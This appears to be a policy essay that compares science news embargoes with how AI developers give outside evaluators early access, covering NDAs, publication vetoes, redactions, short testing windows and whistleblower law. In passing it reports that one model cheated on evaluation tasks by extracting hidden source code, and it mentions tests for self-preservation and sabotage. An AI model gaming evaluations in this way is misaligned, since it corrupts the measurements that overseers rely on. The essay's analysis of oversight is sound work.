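A guaranteed two-week ban takes away about 2 weeks of access, far too little to deter a journalist who would gain the equivalent of 10 weeks by breaking the embargo. If the journalist also risks damages worth 50 weeks of access, a 16% chance of losing in court is enough, since 2 + 0.16 × 50 = 10. Damages can also deter someone who has no future access to lose, if that person has signed an embargo agreement.

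But r may be very small, because a contract doesn't help the developer find out who leaked. If four reviewers and 20 of the developer's staff have seen the same test results and a figure from them appears online, any of the 24 could have leaked it. A private disclosure can also go unnoticed, unlike an early news story, as the Fieldfisher case shows.

A contract also can't bind people who haven't signed it. If a reviewer breaks an NDA by talking to a reporter, the developer can sue the reviewer but has no contract with the reporter. In *Cohen* the majority accepted that a state normally can't punish a newspaper for publishing true information of public importance that it obtained lawfully. No remedy makes information secret again. By the time the court fined Crosland, five months after his disclosure, national media had already reported the Heathrow result.

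### When the contract prevents the checking

A contract can also restrict journalists too much. In September 2012 Gilles-Eric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, published a study reporting that rats fed a genetically modified maize for two years developed more tumours and died earlier than other rats. His team gave the paper early to selected journalists, who first had to sign a confidentiality agreement. *Nature*, which obtained a copy, reported that the agreement forbade them to discuss the paper with other scientists until the embargo ended. If early disclosure "questioned the release of the study", the damages would equal the cost of the research, which the agreement put at several million euros.

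An independent expert could have found serious problems quickly. The study had only ten rats of each sex in each treatment group. Guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development recommend at least 20 for a two-year toxicity study and at least 50 for a cancer study. The team had also used a breed prone to spontaneous tumours, and according to the supplier's figures, only a third of males normally live for two years. European and German food safety agencies raised these objections only after the first headlines. The journal later retracted the paper.

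The signatories got the paper early but couldn't ask outside experts about it, which would have made their stories more accurate. They might have been better off without early access, because they could then have called a toxicologist on the day of publication. An NDA for AI evaluations could have the same effect if it stopped a reviewer from showing a puzzling result to an outside biologist or security specialist. Letting the reviewer consult named experts who sign the same terms could avoid this problem.

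### Legal limits on NDAs about AI risks

An NDA could also stop someone from reporting a danger. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks weren't yet illegal.

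California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly fills this gap. According to the text on FindLaw, it forbids a developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act's transparency rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". This is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

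Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but legislators removed them to address opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that organisations which provide evaluations get no protection from retaliation either. The Act also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent. LawAI adds that New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it protects contractors and covers reports of dangers that break no law.

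The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and no contract could waive its protections. Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed the bill as still before a Senate committee in June 2026. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work, so it probably would not cover a reviewer who tests a model without pay. If a developer pays a testing organisation, the organisation's staff could claim protection against their own employer, but perhaps not against the developer.

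| Person who reports a danger | California, including SB 53 | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee responsible for safety risks | Protected for catastrophic risks and violations of law | Protected |
| Developer's other employees | Protected for violations of law | Protected |
| Individual contractor whom the developer pays | Generally not protected | Protected |
| Outside reviewer whom the developer doesn't pay | Not protected | Probably not protected against the developer |

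If a developer sued a reviewer for reporting a danger, the reviewer could still argue that enforcing the NDA would be against public policy. That argument worked for the newspaper in the Ohio case about criminal investigators. But Simonett wrote that courts should invalidate promises on such grounds only "in the clearest of cases", so few reviewers would want to rely on it.

The number of people in this position may soon grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Unless the law changes, auditors who want the right to report a danger to the authorities would be wise to have it written into their contracts. Even then, the developer might be free to choose a different auditor for its next model.

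## On what terms do outside reviewers see AI models and results before release today?

AI developers rely mainly on signed contracts, whereas science journals rely mainly on reporters' wish to keep their early access. The contracts often give the developer a say in what a reviewer publishes as well as when.

Developers still largely decide whether to grant outside reviewers access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes access under the current system as voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Each developer and reviewer must still agree on what the reviewer may publish.

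### What OpenAI's contracts require

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces several clauses, which OpenAI calls illustrative, from the contracts the company's outside reviewers sign. The clauses use different names for the same parties, which suggests they come from more than one contract, so a particular reviewer may not have agreed to all of them.

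**Confidentiality.** Reviewers sign NDAs. Confidential information includes almost anything a reviewer learns on the job about OpenAI's business, products and research, and the reviewer may use it only to do the work for OpenAI. It also includes the reviewer's own work product, so findings are confidential from the moment they exist. By contrast, a reporter under a news embargo must keep the journal's paper confidential but owns the article they write about it. The terms of the reviewer's contract are also confidential, so a reviewer who finds them too strict may need OpenAI's permission to say so in any detail.

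OpenAI lets outside reviewers use their work in research and academic publications if the use is noncommercial and they disclose nothing confidential without its advance written permission. Reviewers must also submit each publication to OpenAI and get written approval before it appears.

"Non-Public Models" and their outputs are confidential, along with anything a reviewer discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the date the reviewer proposes to publish, so a model's release changes the status of some results. But the definition includes separate versions and snapshots of a model, and reviewers often test versions the public never gets. These may be early checkpoints, which are copies saved during development, or "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests. Results from these versions stay confidential after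 the finished model comes out.

In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information to the reviewer, except for trade secrets, which the reviewer must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. If this clause covered what a reviewer learned about GPT-5 in July 2025, the reviewer could not freely discuss it until July 2027, when it would have little practical use. The same excerpt exempts non-commercial research results that come from the publicly available version.

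A reviewer may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception wouldn't cover a reviewer who decides to warn the authorities about a danger without being legally required to.

Suppose a reviewer finds that an early checkpoint can plan a cyberattack, and OpenAI releases a modified version three weeks later. The reviewer can repeat the test on the public model and publish that result under the confidentiality exemption. The reviewer can publish the original result only with OpenAI's consent or after the two years end. The reviewer can't repeat the test on the public model if it relied on something ordinary users never see, such as the model's unedited reasoning.

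### A date and a veto

An embargo ends at a set time, whatever the source thinks of the story. *Nature* can't extend one just because a reporter has found a scientist who thinks the paper is wrong. But when a developer has a right of approval, reviewers can't publish until it agrees, and the clauses OpenAI published set no deadline for its answer and list no grounds for refusal. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is a broad ground, since a developer and a reviewer could easily disagree about whether an alarming interpretation of a test is accurate.

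The release of a model works partly like an embargo date, because reviewers can then publish results from the public version. But the developer chooses the date, can postpone it, and may decide never to release the model.

A veto also affects what readers can infer from the reports they see. Suppose reviewers finish 100 reviews, of which 20 are unfavourable. An embargo would delay all 100, but readers would then learn that 20% were unfavourable. If developers used a veto to block half of the unfavourable reviews, readers would see 90 reports, of which 10, or 11%, were unfavourable. Readers could not distinguish this from a case in which the models were safer. These numbers are invented, and the real share of blocked reports could be zero, but outsiders cannot easily check because a blocked report normally leaves no public trace.

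Developers do have a reason to ask for more than a promise to wait until release day. An embargo suits information that becomes harmless once it is public, such as the existence of a new model, but details of how the developer trained it can help a rival for months after release. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list other dangers of outside access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, and access that lasts longer than it should. They say these concerns lead developers to restrict access, which leaves evaluators without information they need. Google, itself a developer, supported the project, but reviewers also accept much of the argument.

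### How developers have used their powers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models without payment, is one outside reviewer with early access. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check the report for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and in the report it called it "very reasonable" for developers to check for sensitive intellectual property.

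METR nevertheless warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and advised them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR (2026) repeated the warning in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol the following June.

In both cases the contract gave OpenAI a broad power, but an informal understanding limited it in practice. Reputation therefore still matters, but here it restrains the developer, because OpenAI would presumably look bad if people learned that it had suppressed a finding about danger. To its credit, OpenAI also approved two reports that publicly disclosed its veto.

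Some cuts are minor. METR's Lucas Sato said the public report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent the company. He said none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

Anthropic follows a different procedure. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The summary appeared in the system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a new model. METR's sign-off protects it from having to endorse wording it thinks is false. But readers see only the agreed text, so they can't tell whether Anthropic softened anything.

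The same procedure applied to Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) dated its observations September 23 and published them on November 9, nearly seven weeks later. On November 5, METR had published another report that referred to the same version of the model only as "Model 3 Early". This fits METR's rules, which limit information about unreleased models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames even among themselves (METR, 2026). The delay looks much like a news embargo, except that the developer could also edit METR's report.

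METR's report of November 5, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

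A UK House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and had estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

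That arrangement doesn't make the redactions expire, but it is better than a silent veto, because readers know that evidence is missing and that METR has seen it. They still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which METR says was often open to more than one interpretation.

A reviewer who has seen both the full and redacted versions of a document can also say whether the redactions were fair. METR (2025) judged those in an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models "justified on balance". Reviews can also lead to changes. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix on how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

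### Terms at other developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, compared eight developers' arrangements for models they released in 2025. Much of its information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey.

| Developer | What outside reviewers may publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests before release: only with approval. Independent tests of the released model: freely |
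| Anthropic | Independent reports, after company review and possible redaction |
| xAI | Independent reports, after company review and possible redaction |
| Google DeepMind | No right to publish listed; company staff rate the severity of the findings and write the reports |
| Z.ai | Independent reports, freely once the model is out |

For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the institute found no mention of outside evaluations that met the standard it was checking.

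Z.ai, a Chinese developer, describes the terms closest to a news embargo, since its reviewers wait for the release and can then publish without permission. Google DeepMind's terms are the least like an embargo. Its reviewers choose their own methods, but they hand over their data and analysis to the company. The company doesn't name the reviewers, so readers of the resulting report can't ask them whether it reflects what they found.

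Reviewers can avoid these contracts by waiting until a model is released. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Three had no company involvement, and all three covered models from Chinese developers, namely DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. In those cases METR was like a reporter who hears a story elsewhere and hasn't agreed to an embargo. However, an evaluation done after release can't influence the decision to release the model.

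### How long reviewers get

Reviewers need time before release as well as the right to publish. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

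Both wordings allow less. AEF-1's figure may not apply to a modest update of an existing model, and "appropriate for most" is weaker than a fixed minimum, although Charnock and colleagues treat it as a requirement. Under the Code, signatories also don't have to use outside evaluators if they have shown that a model is comparably safe, or if they can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

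*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, collects these two passages and the access dates that developers and METR had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and the blogger spot-checked it. The table's figures for GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the two 2025 Claude models come from the system cards and METR report quoted in that post, and the rest come from METR's own reports. The last column counts Mondays to Fridays and ignores public holidays.

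| Model | Reviewer | Period of early access | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | July 10 to preliminary results on August 1 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AI Security Institute | September 22 to release on September 29 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | November 4 to preliminary report on November 14 | 9 |
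| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI Security Institute | 8 days from November 13 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | April 2 to April 9 | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

Only GPT-5 comes close to the yardstick. METR would have had exactly 20 working days with the model if its access lasted until the day before OpenAI released it on August 7, but METR describes the evaluation itself as taking three weeks. At the other extreme, the AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model.

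METR's time with Anthropic's models has grown. It did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, in a single week. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days and access to the model's visible reasoning (METR, 2026). That is twice as long, but half of what the Code calls appropriate. The table can't show whether the industry has improved, because it mixes reviewers with different jobs and many developers disclose no dates.

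Google DeepMind and xAI reported longer periods to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind said its longest continuous access before release lasted between three and five weeks, and xAI said the longest access it had given lasted more than five weeks. Either could meet the 20-day yardstick, but neither company named its reviewers, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm the figures.

The dates of an access period can also overstate how much useful testing time reviewers had. METR received one checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4 and another on November 7. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the second checkpoint was final, and on November 12 that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent its preliminary report on November 14. Apart from results labeled as coming from an early checkpoint, the published report uses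 only data collected after the warning. METR had until publication on November 19 to finish, but much of its first week of testing was wasted.

Charnock and colleagues say that reviewers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. They lack the time to design new tests, build the software that a model needs for a long task, or repeat failed runs. A longer review takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the reviewer tests something different from what the public gets. This can happen within ten days, as it did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the objection applies to short windows as well.

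### When reviewers lean on the developer's results

A reviewer with little time has to rely more on what the developer already knows. METR based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on background information about earlier models and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this information with its own tests.

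METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a reviewer's conclusion can depend on information from the developer. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

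The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the company under review giving honest and complete information. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked OpenAI to confirm a series of assumptions, including that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR published a summary of the answers and said it had not independently verified them. A reviewer who doubts a developer's unpublished scores has no second source comparable to the rival laboratory that a science reporter can call about a paper.

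Sometimes outsiders review only the developer's own work. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach a high level of biological or cyber capability. Few organisations outside the large developers could run such an experiment, so OpenAI gave outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This process is close to peer review and, unlike most approval procedures, gave readers a public record of where the reviewers and the developer had disagreed.

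### Government testers

Governments also get early access. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, a figure they take from the institute's public report on trends in frontier AI. The institute tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and tried to get past its safeguards. It examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation. Developers' system cards describe some of this work, and Anthropic has also disclosed in its cards how long the institute had for testing.

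The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on May 5, 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the current administration's directives.

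The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and evaluators from across the government can take part, in classified settings if necessary. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

In its announcement, NIST does not commit to publishing the results. The agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition, none of which requires disclosure to the public. Developers have disclosed a few details. For example, according to Claude Opus 4.5's system card, CAISI had a one-week window with at least two or three days of red teaming.

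Secrecy is easier to justify in government testing than in a commercial review, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could be dangerous. But an embargo ends in publication, and government test results don't have to be published. If CAISI finds a serious problem in a model and the developer shelves the model, the early readers may be the only ones who ever learn of the result.

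## What does the news model predict for AI evaluations, and does it fit?

If early access to AI evaluations works like a news embargo, four things should follow:

1. The first public account of a result should be more accurate, as long as the early readers have enough time and may ask outsiders for advice.
2. Findings should appear at the moment the source chooses, so outside reviews of a model should tend to arrive in the middle of its launch publicity.
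3. The source should pick the early readers, and they should come to depend on it.
4. Findings that someone reaches independently should be free of the embargo, but the source may punish their publication anyway.

### Is the first account more accurate?

Defenders of embargoes argue that haste causes errors. Ginger Pinholster, then director of public programmes at *Science*, told Cartwright that when one outlet breaks an embargo, the others scramble to catch up and sometimes publish flawed articles. David Dickson, the editor of SciDev.Net, a website about science in developing countries, thought that a reporter frantic to publish first will not research the story well.

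These are opinions rather than counts of errors. When Cartwright wrote, the journal *Physical Review Letters* had gone more than 30 years without anything like an embargo, so a researcher could compare the number of mistakes in news stories about its papers with the number in stories about physics papers in *Nature* and *Science*. The comparison would be rough because the journals attract different papers and different reporters, but it would be better than impressions.

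Extra time also helps only if reporters can show the work to someone able to find its faults. The Harvard–Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics gave about a dozen reporters early word of a claimed detection of gravitational waves from the early universe. It used a "close-hold" embargo which, like the Séralini agreement, limited whom reporters could consult as well as when they could publish. According to Physics Today's *Critics condemn restrictions forced on science media* (2016), the reporters could talk only to scientists who had already seen the papers, and the centre's list named only theoreticians. An experimentalist would have been more likely to spot that the signal came from cosmic dust.

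In AI, evaluators have more often been short of time. Anthropic gave Apollo Research one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, then released the model on February 5. Apollo therefore had at most eight working days with the second checkpoint before the release, and according to miclchen, it has indicated that its testing window was shorter than the dates suggest. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop.

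A reporter who runs out of time will often file a story anyway, because a competitor will. Apollo was under less of this pressure, and declining to give a verdict was probably better than rushing one. But Anthropic still released the model, and the public got no assessment from Apollo. So early access did little to make the first account more accurate in this case, as the news model predicts when time is short.

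### The cryptographers' panel

A case from November 2026 went better. An unreleased Claude model had produced results on lattice cryptography, a leading type of encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic does this research partly to find out what its models can do, so the results also served as a capability evaluation. The company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16 and published four papers on November 30 (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

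Several of the early readers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers. They had two weeks to read the papers, and the panel published its own assessment on the day the papers came out. The main result was a quantum attack on "structured" lattices, which underlie two US encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack is asymptotic, meaning that its advantage appears as the size n of each structured component grows. With the number of components fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components. Against the smallest versions in use, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

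A reporter could easily miss that context. The panel was also a little less reassuring than Anthropic, which stressed that the papers had no practical consequences for today's security systems. CIRG agreed that the attack was far from practical but thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, and it advised users to choose the highest security level each application can support.

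The terms of this early access are less clear. Neither CIRG's assessment nor its website mentions a confidentiality agreement, a right of approval or a penalty for leaks. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) summarises the fullest account, which comes from Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. Drake said that about 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, that Anthropic then sent out roughly 26 results, and that the reviewers discussed them on ordinary tools such as Slack. If so, they could consult one another, unlike the reporters in the gravitational-wave case. Drake also said that Anthropic's estimate of the operations needed for the attack fell from about 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before publication, which would mean the waiting period improved a published number. However, Basis Desk's article is an AI-written summary of another outlet's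 report, so these details need confirmation. The gap between 26 results and four papers doesn't show that Anthropic held anything back, because one paper can contain several results.

It is hard to tell how much the two weeks added. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits, who is not a member of CIRG, published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) the day after the release. Ryan also concluded that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green took a day to publish *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), an assessment of more than 2,000 words on two earlier Anthropic results. An expert can apparently reach a sensible view of such papers quickly. However, Ryan could draw on the panel's statement, and even a day is a long wait for people worried about their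 bank accounts.

### What the public heard first

Before the panel reported, a much more alarming rumour had spread on social media that an AI company could factor large numbers quickly, which would defeat RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* attributes the speculation partly to vague posts by employees and to researchers who said they had seen the findings. Drake blamed accidental leaks from too large a group of reviewers.

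Even the panel's launch made things worse. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website, which listed 21 eminent cryptographers and a "forthcoming" statement. According to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026), Weis then had to explain that CIRG was independent and that the post was not a hint. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes the irony that people took a body set up for calm communication as evidence of a catastrophe, and wishes everyone had waited for the disclosure.

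The drawback of waiting is that the people best able to correct a rumour have often promised to say nothing while it circulates. Similarly, reporters covering the Mars water story in 2000 couldn't check what they had heard with the scientists. After the lattice papers came out, Chris Peikert, a panel member, explained publicly that the attack applied only to lattices with a certain algebraic structure. An early sentence from the panel saying so might have prevented some of the alarm.

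But it might also have misled people. On the night of the release, Pearl (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be 'Nothingburger' in a Good Way* that the lattice papers explained the rumours. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had been consulting the US government about what to disclose and when.

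The rumours may therefore have had more than one source. CIRG described the lattice papers well, but its statement covered only those papers, so even a careful reader would have had an incomplete picture of what the companies had found. The prediction about accuracy seems right for the material a source hands over, if reviewers have enough time with it, but early access can't improve accuracy about what the source keeps back.

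### Whose timetable?

David Whitehouse, the former BBC editor, complained to Cartwright that embargoes "dragoon" everyone into reporting the same news at the same time, which suits journals because they know which day the press will mention them. The timing can also affect what a story contains. In January 2010 Ivan Oransky, then at Reuters Health, had early copies of two studies of opioid drugs. One, in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, linked high doses, even prescribed ones, to a greater risk of overdose. The other, a Cochrane review, found that the drugs carry no high risk of addiction when patients take them as prescribed. Oransky wanted to put both in one story, but the embargo on the review lasted a day longer, and the review's publisher refused to change the date. Reuters Health had the resources for only one opioid story that week, so it covered the overdose study alone. Other outlets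 did the same, and the more reassuring review got less attention, according to CJR's *The Upshot of Embargoes* (2010).

Each publisher chose a convenient date for its own paper, and the combination unintentionally kept a relevant finding out of the news.

AI developers have at least as much control over timing, because reviewers often can't publish until launch day, when the developer has its own benchmark scores, demonstrations and customer quotes ready. Readers could learn from the system card, which Anthropic wrote, that Apollo had given no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The lattice results also had to compete for attention with an announcement by Anthropic's chief executive that the company would delay its next model by six weeks over safety. News agencies reported the two together, as in Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* (2026). The timing could be a coincidence, but Anthropic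 controlled both dates.

Launch day is a reasonable time for a critical review to appear, because customers are deciding whether to use the model and journalists are paying attention. A review published a month later may be more thorough but have far fewer readers. But a reviewer held to launch day can't choose a better day or respond to the developer's claims before they spread.

A developer can also move the date more easily than a journal can. Drake said that Anthropic planned to publish the lattice papers on Wednesday, November 25, moved the release to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then moved it again to Monday. *Nature* published a story on November 26 speculating about a cryptographic breakthrough. A journal in that position would usually lift the embargo for everyone. If Drake's dates are right, Anthropic instead waited another three days, over a weekend when the rumours got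 worse. It may have had good reasons, such as giving the panel time to finish.

Even so, Anthropic does not seem to have been the first to publish the news. Otto reports that the papers came out late on Monday. A Florida radio station's website had a story about the attack at 3:10 p.m. Eastern time that day (Brumfiel, *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Three independent researchers had confirmed the result, according to the same story on a New York station's site (NPR, 2026). This may have been ordinary reporting by someone who had not agreed to hold the story. The prediction about timing holds well for formal reviews, where a contract ties the reviewer to the launch, and less well for a striking result that dozens of people have seen.

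### Choosing the readers

In January 2016 Caltech gave only a dozen reporters early access to evidence of a possible ninth planet. Pallab Ghosh of the BBC complained in an open letter that other journalists on deadline had no chance to question the researchers, find independent opinions or digest the paper. Physics Today reports that Vincent Kiernan, who wrote the 2006 book *Embargoed Science*, thought Caltech wanted elite reporters to cover the story in a certain way and so shape everyone else's coverage.

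The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has chosen which reporters get early access and put them under a close-hold embargo. In April 2014, reporters from seven major news organisations, including the *New York Times* and CNN, agreed to question only people the government had approved until the FDA lifted the restriction. The agency tried to keep the arrangement secret, but the *Times* mentioned it in a sentence of its story. The science journalist Charles Seife, who later sued the agency for records about the practice, said that these briefings broke the FDA's own stated policy. The limit on questioning mainly protects the agency from informed criticism on the first day. FDA decisions can move share prices, which is a reason for caution, but a ban on publishing already deals with most of that danger.

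The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) chose who received early copies partly on commercial grounds. In 2024 it began refusing them to publications that write mainly for doctors, including MedPage Today. Its spokesperson said that the publisher now had several journals of its own for clinicians and that many of these outlets' articles summarised NEJM papers. Oransky inferred that the journal now saw them as competitors. The publisher backed down on a credential rule of this kind when health journalists protested together, something a single reporter could hardly have achieved.

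Kiernan's wider criticism is that embargoes constrain the reporters who get early access. According to Yong in *Does science journalism falter or flourish under embargo?*, he called embargoes "velvet handcuffs" at a conference debate. On this view, reporters come to rely on a weekly supply of ready-made stories and fear that an editor will ask why they missed the paper everyone else covered. This keeps them busy without anyone having to threaten them, so they spend less time looking for stories that the scientific establishment would prefer them not to find.

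Yong, defending embargoes, objected that critics blame them for the faults of press releases. An embargo only fixes a time, and reporters copy press releases because newsrooms have too few staff and too many deadlines. The broadcaster Geoff Watts pointed out that a predictable schedule lets reporters plan which stories deserve a proper investigation, and that without it newspapers would still cover the biggest discoveries but drop many smaller ones. When Fiona Fox of the Science Media Centre pressed Kiernan for evidence that embargoes had reduced investigative reporting, he conceded that the real problem was the competitive system in which journalists work. His concession doesn't affect the claim that sources choose their readers, but it makes it much less certain that embargoes cause the dependence.

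AI developers also choose who gets early access, and some evaluators have had periods without it. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, then appears to have had no early access until some time in 2024. By late August of that year it had OpenAI's o1-mini, with 12 days until testing ended, and it got o1-preview six days later, according to miclchen. The reasons for the gap may have been practical, since Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support. Nothing public suggests that the gap was a punishment.

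There seems to be no public case of a developer cutting off a reviewer because of an unfavourable report. This is limited reassurance, because a developer can instead choose a different reviewer for the next model, and a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement might not be free to complain.

METR works unpaid, which removes one reason to please developers, but it still needs their permission to see the next model early. A reviewer also has fewer sources than a journalist. If all sources are equally valuable, a science reporter who gets early papers from 40 journals loses 2.5% of the supply when one journal withdraws access, while a reviewer who works with four developers loses 25% when one does.

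The cryptographers' panel depended less on keeping its access. Its members hold posts at universities and companies and serve CIRG in a personal capacity, so none of them needs Anthropic's next set of papers to earn a living. They did have some interest in staying on good terms with AI companies, because they urged them to share more findings, including which systems had resisted attack. They still published a warning that the attack would probably improve. On this evidence, developers clearly choose their readers, but it is plausible and unproven that reviewers soften their findings to keep access.

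### Findings that nobody handed over

In the debate that Yong covered, Mark Henderson, then science editor of *The Times*, called an embargo a "bilateral agreement about information provision". Such an agreement leaves reporters free to publish what they learn by another route.

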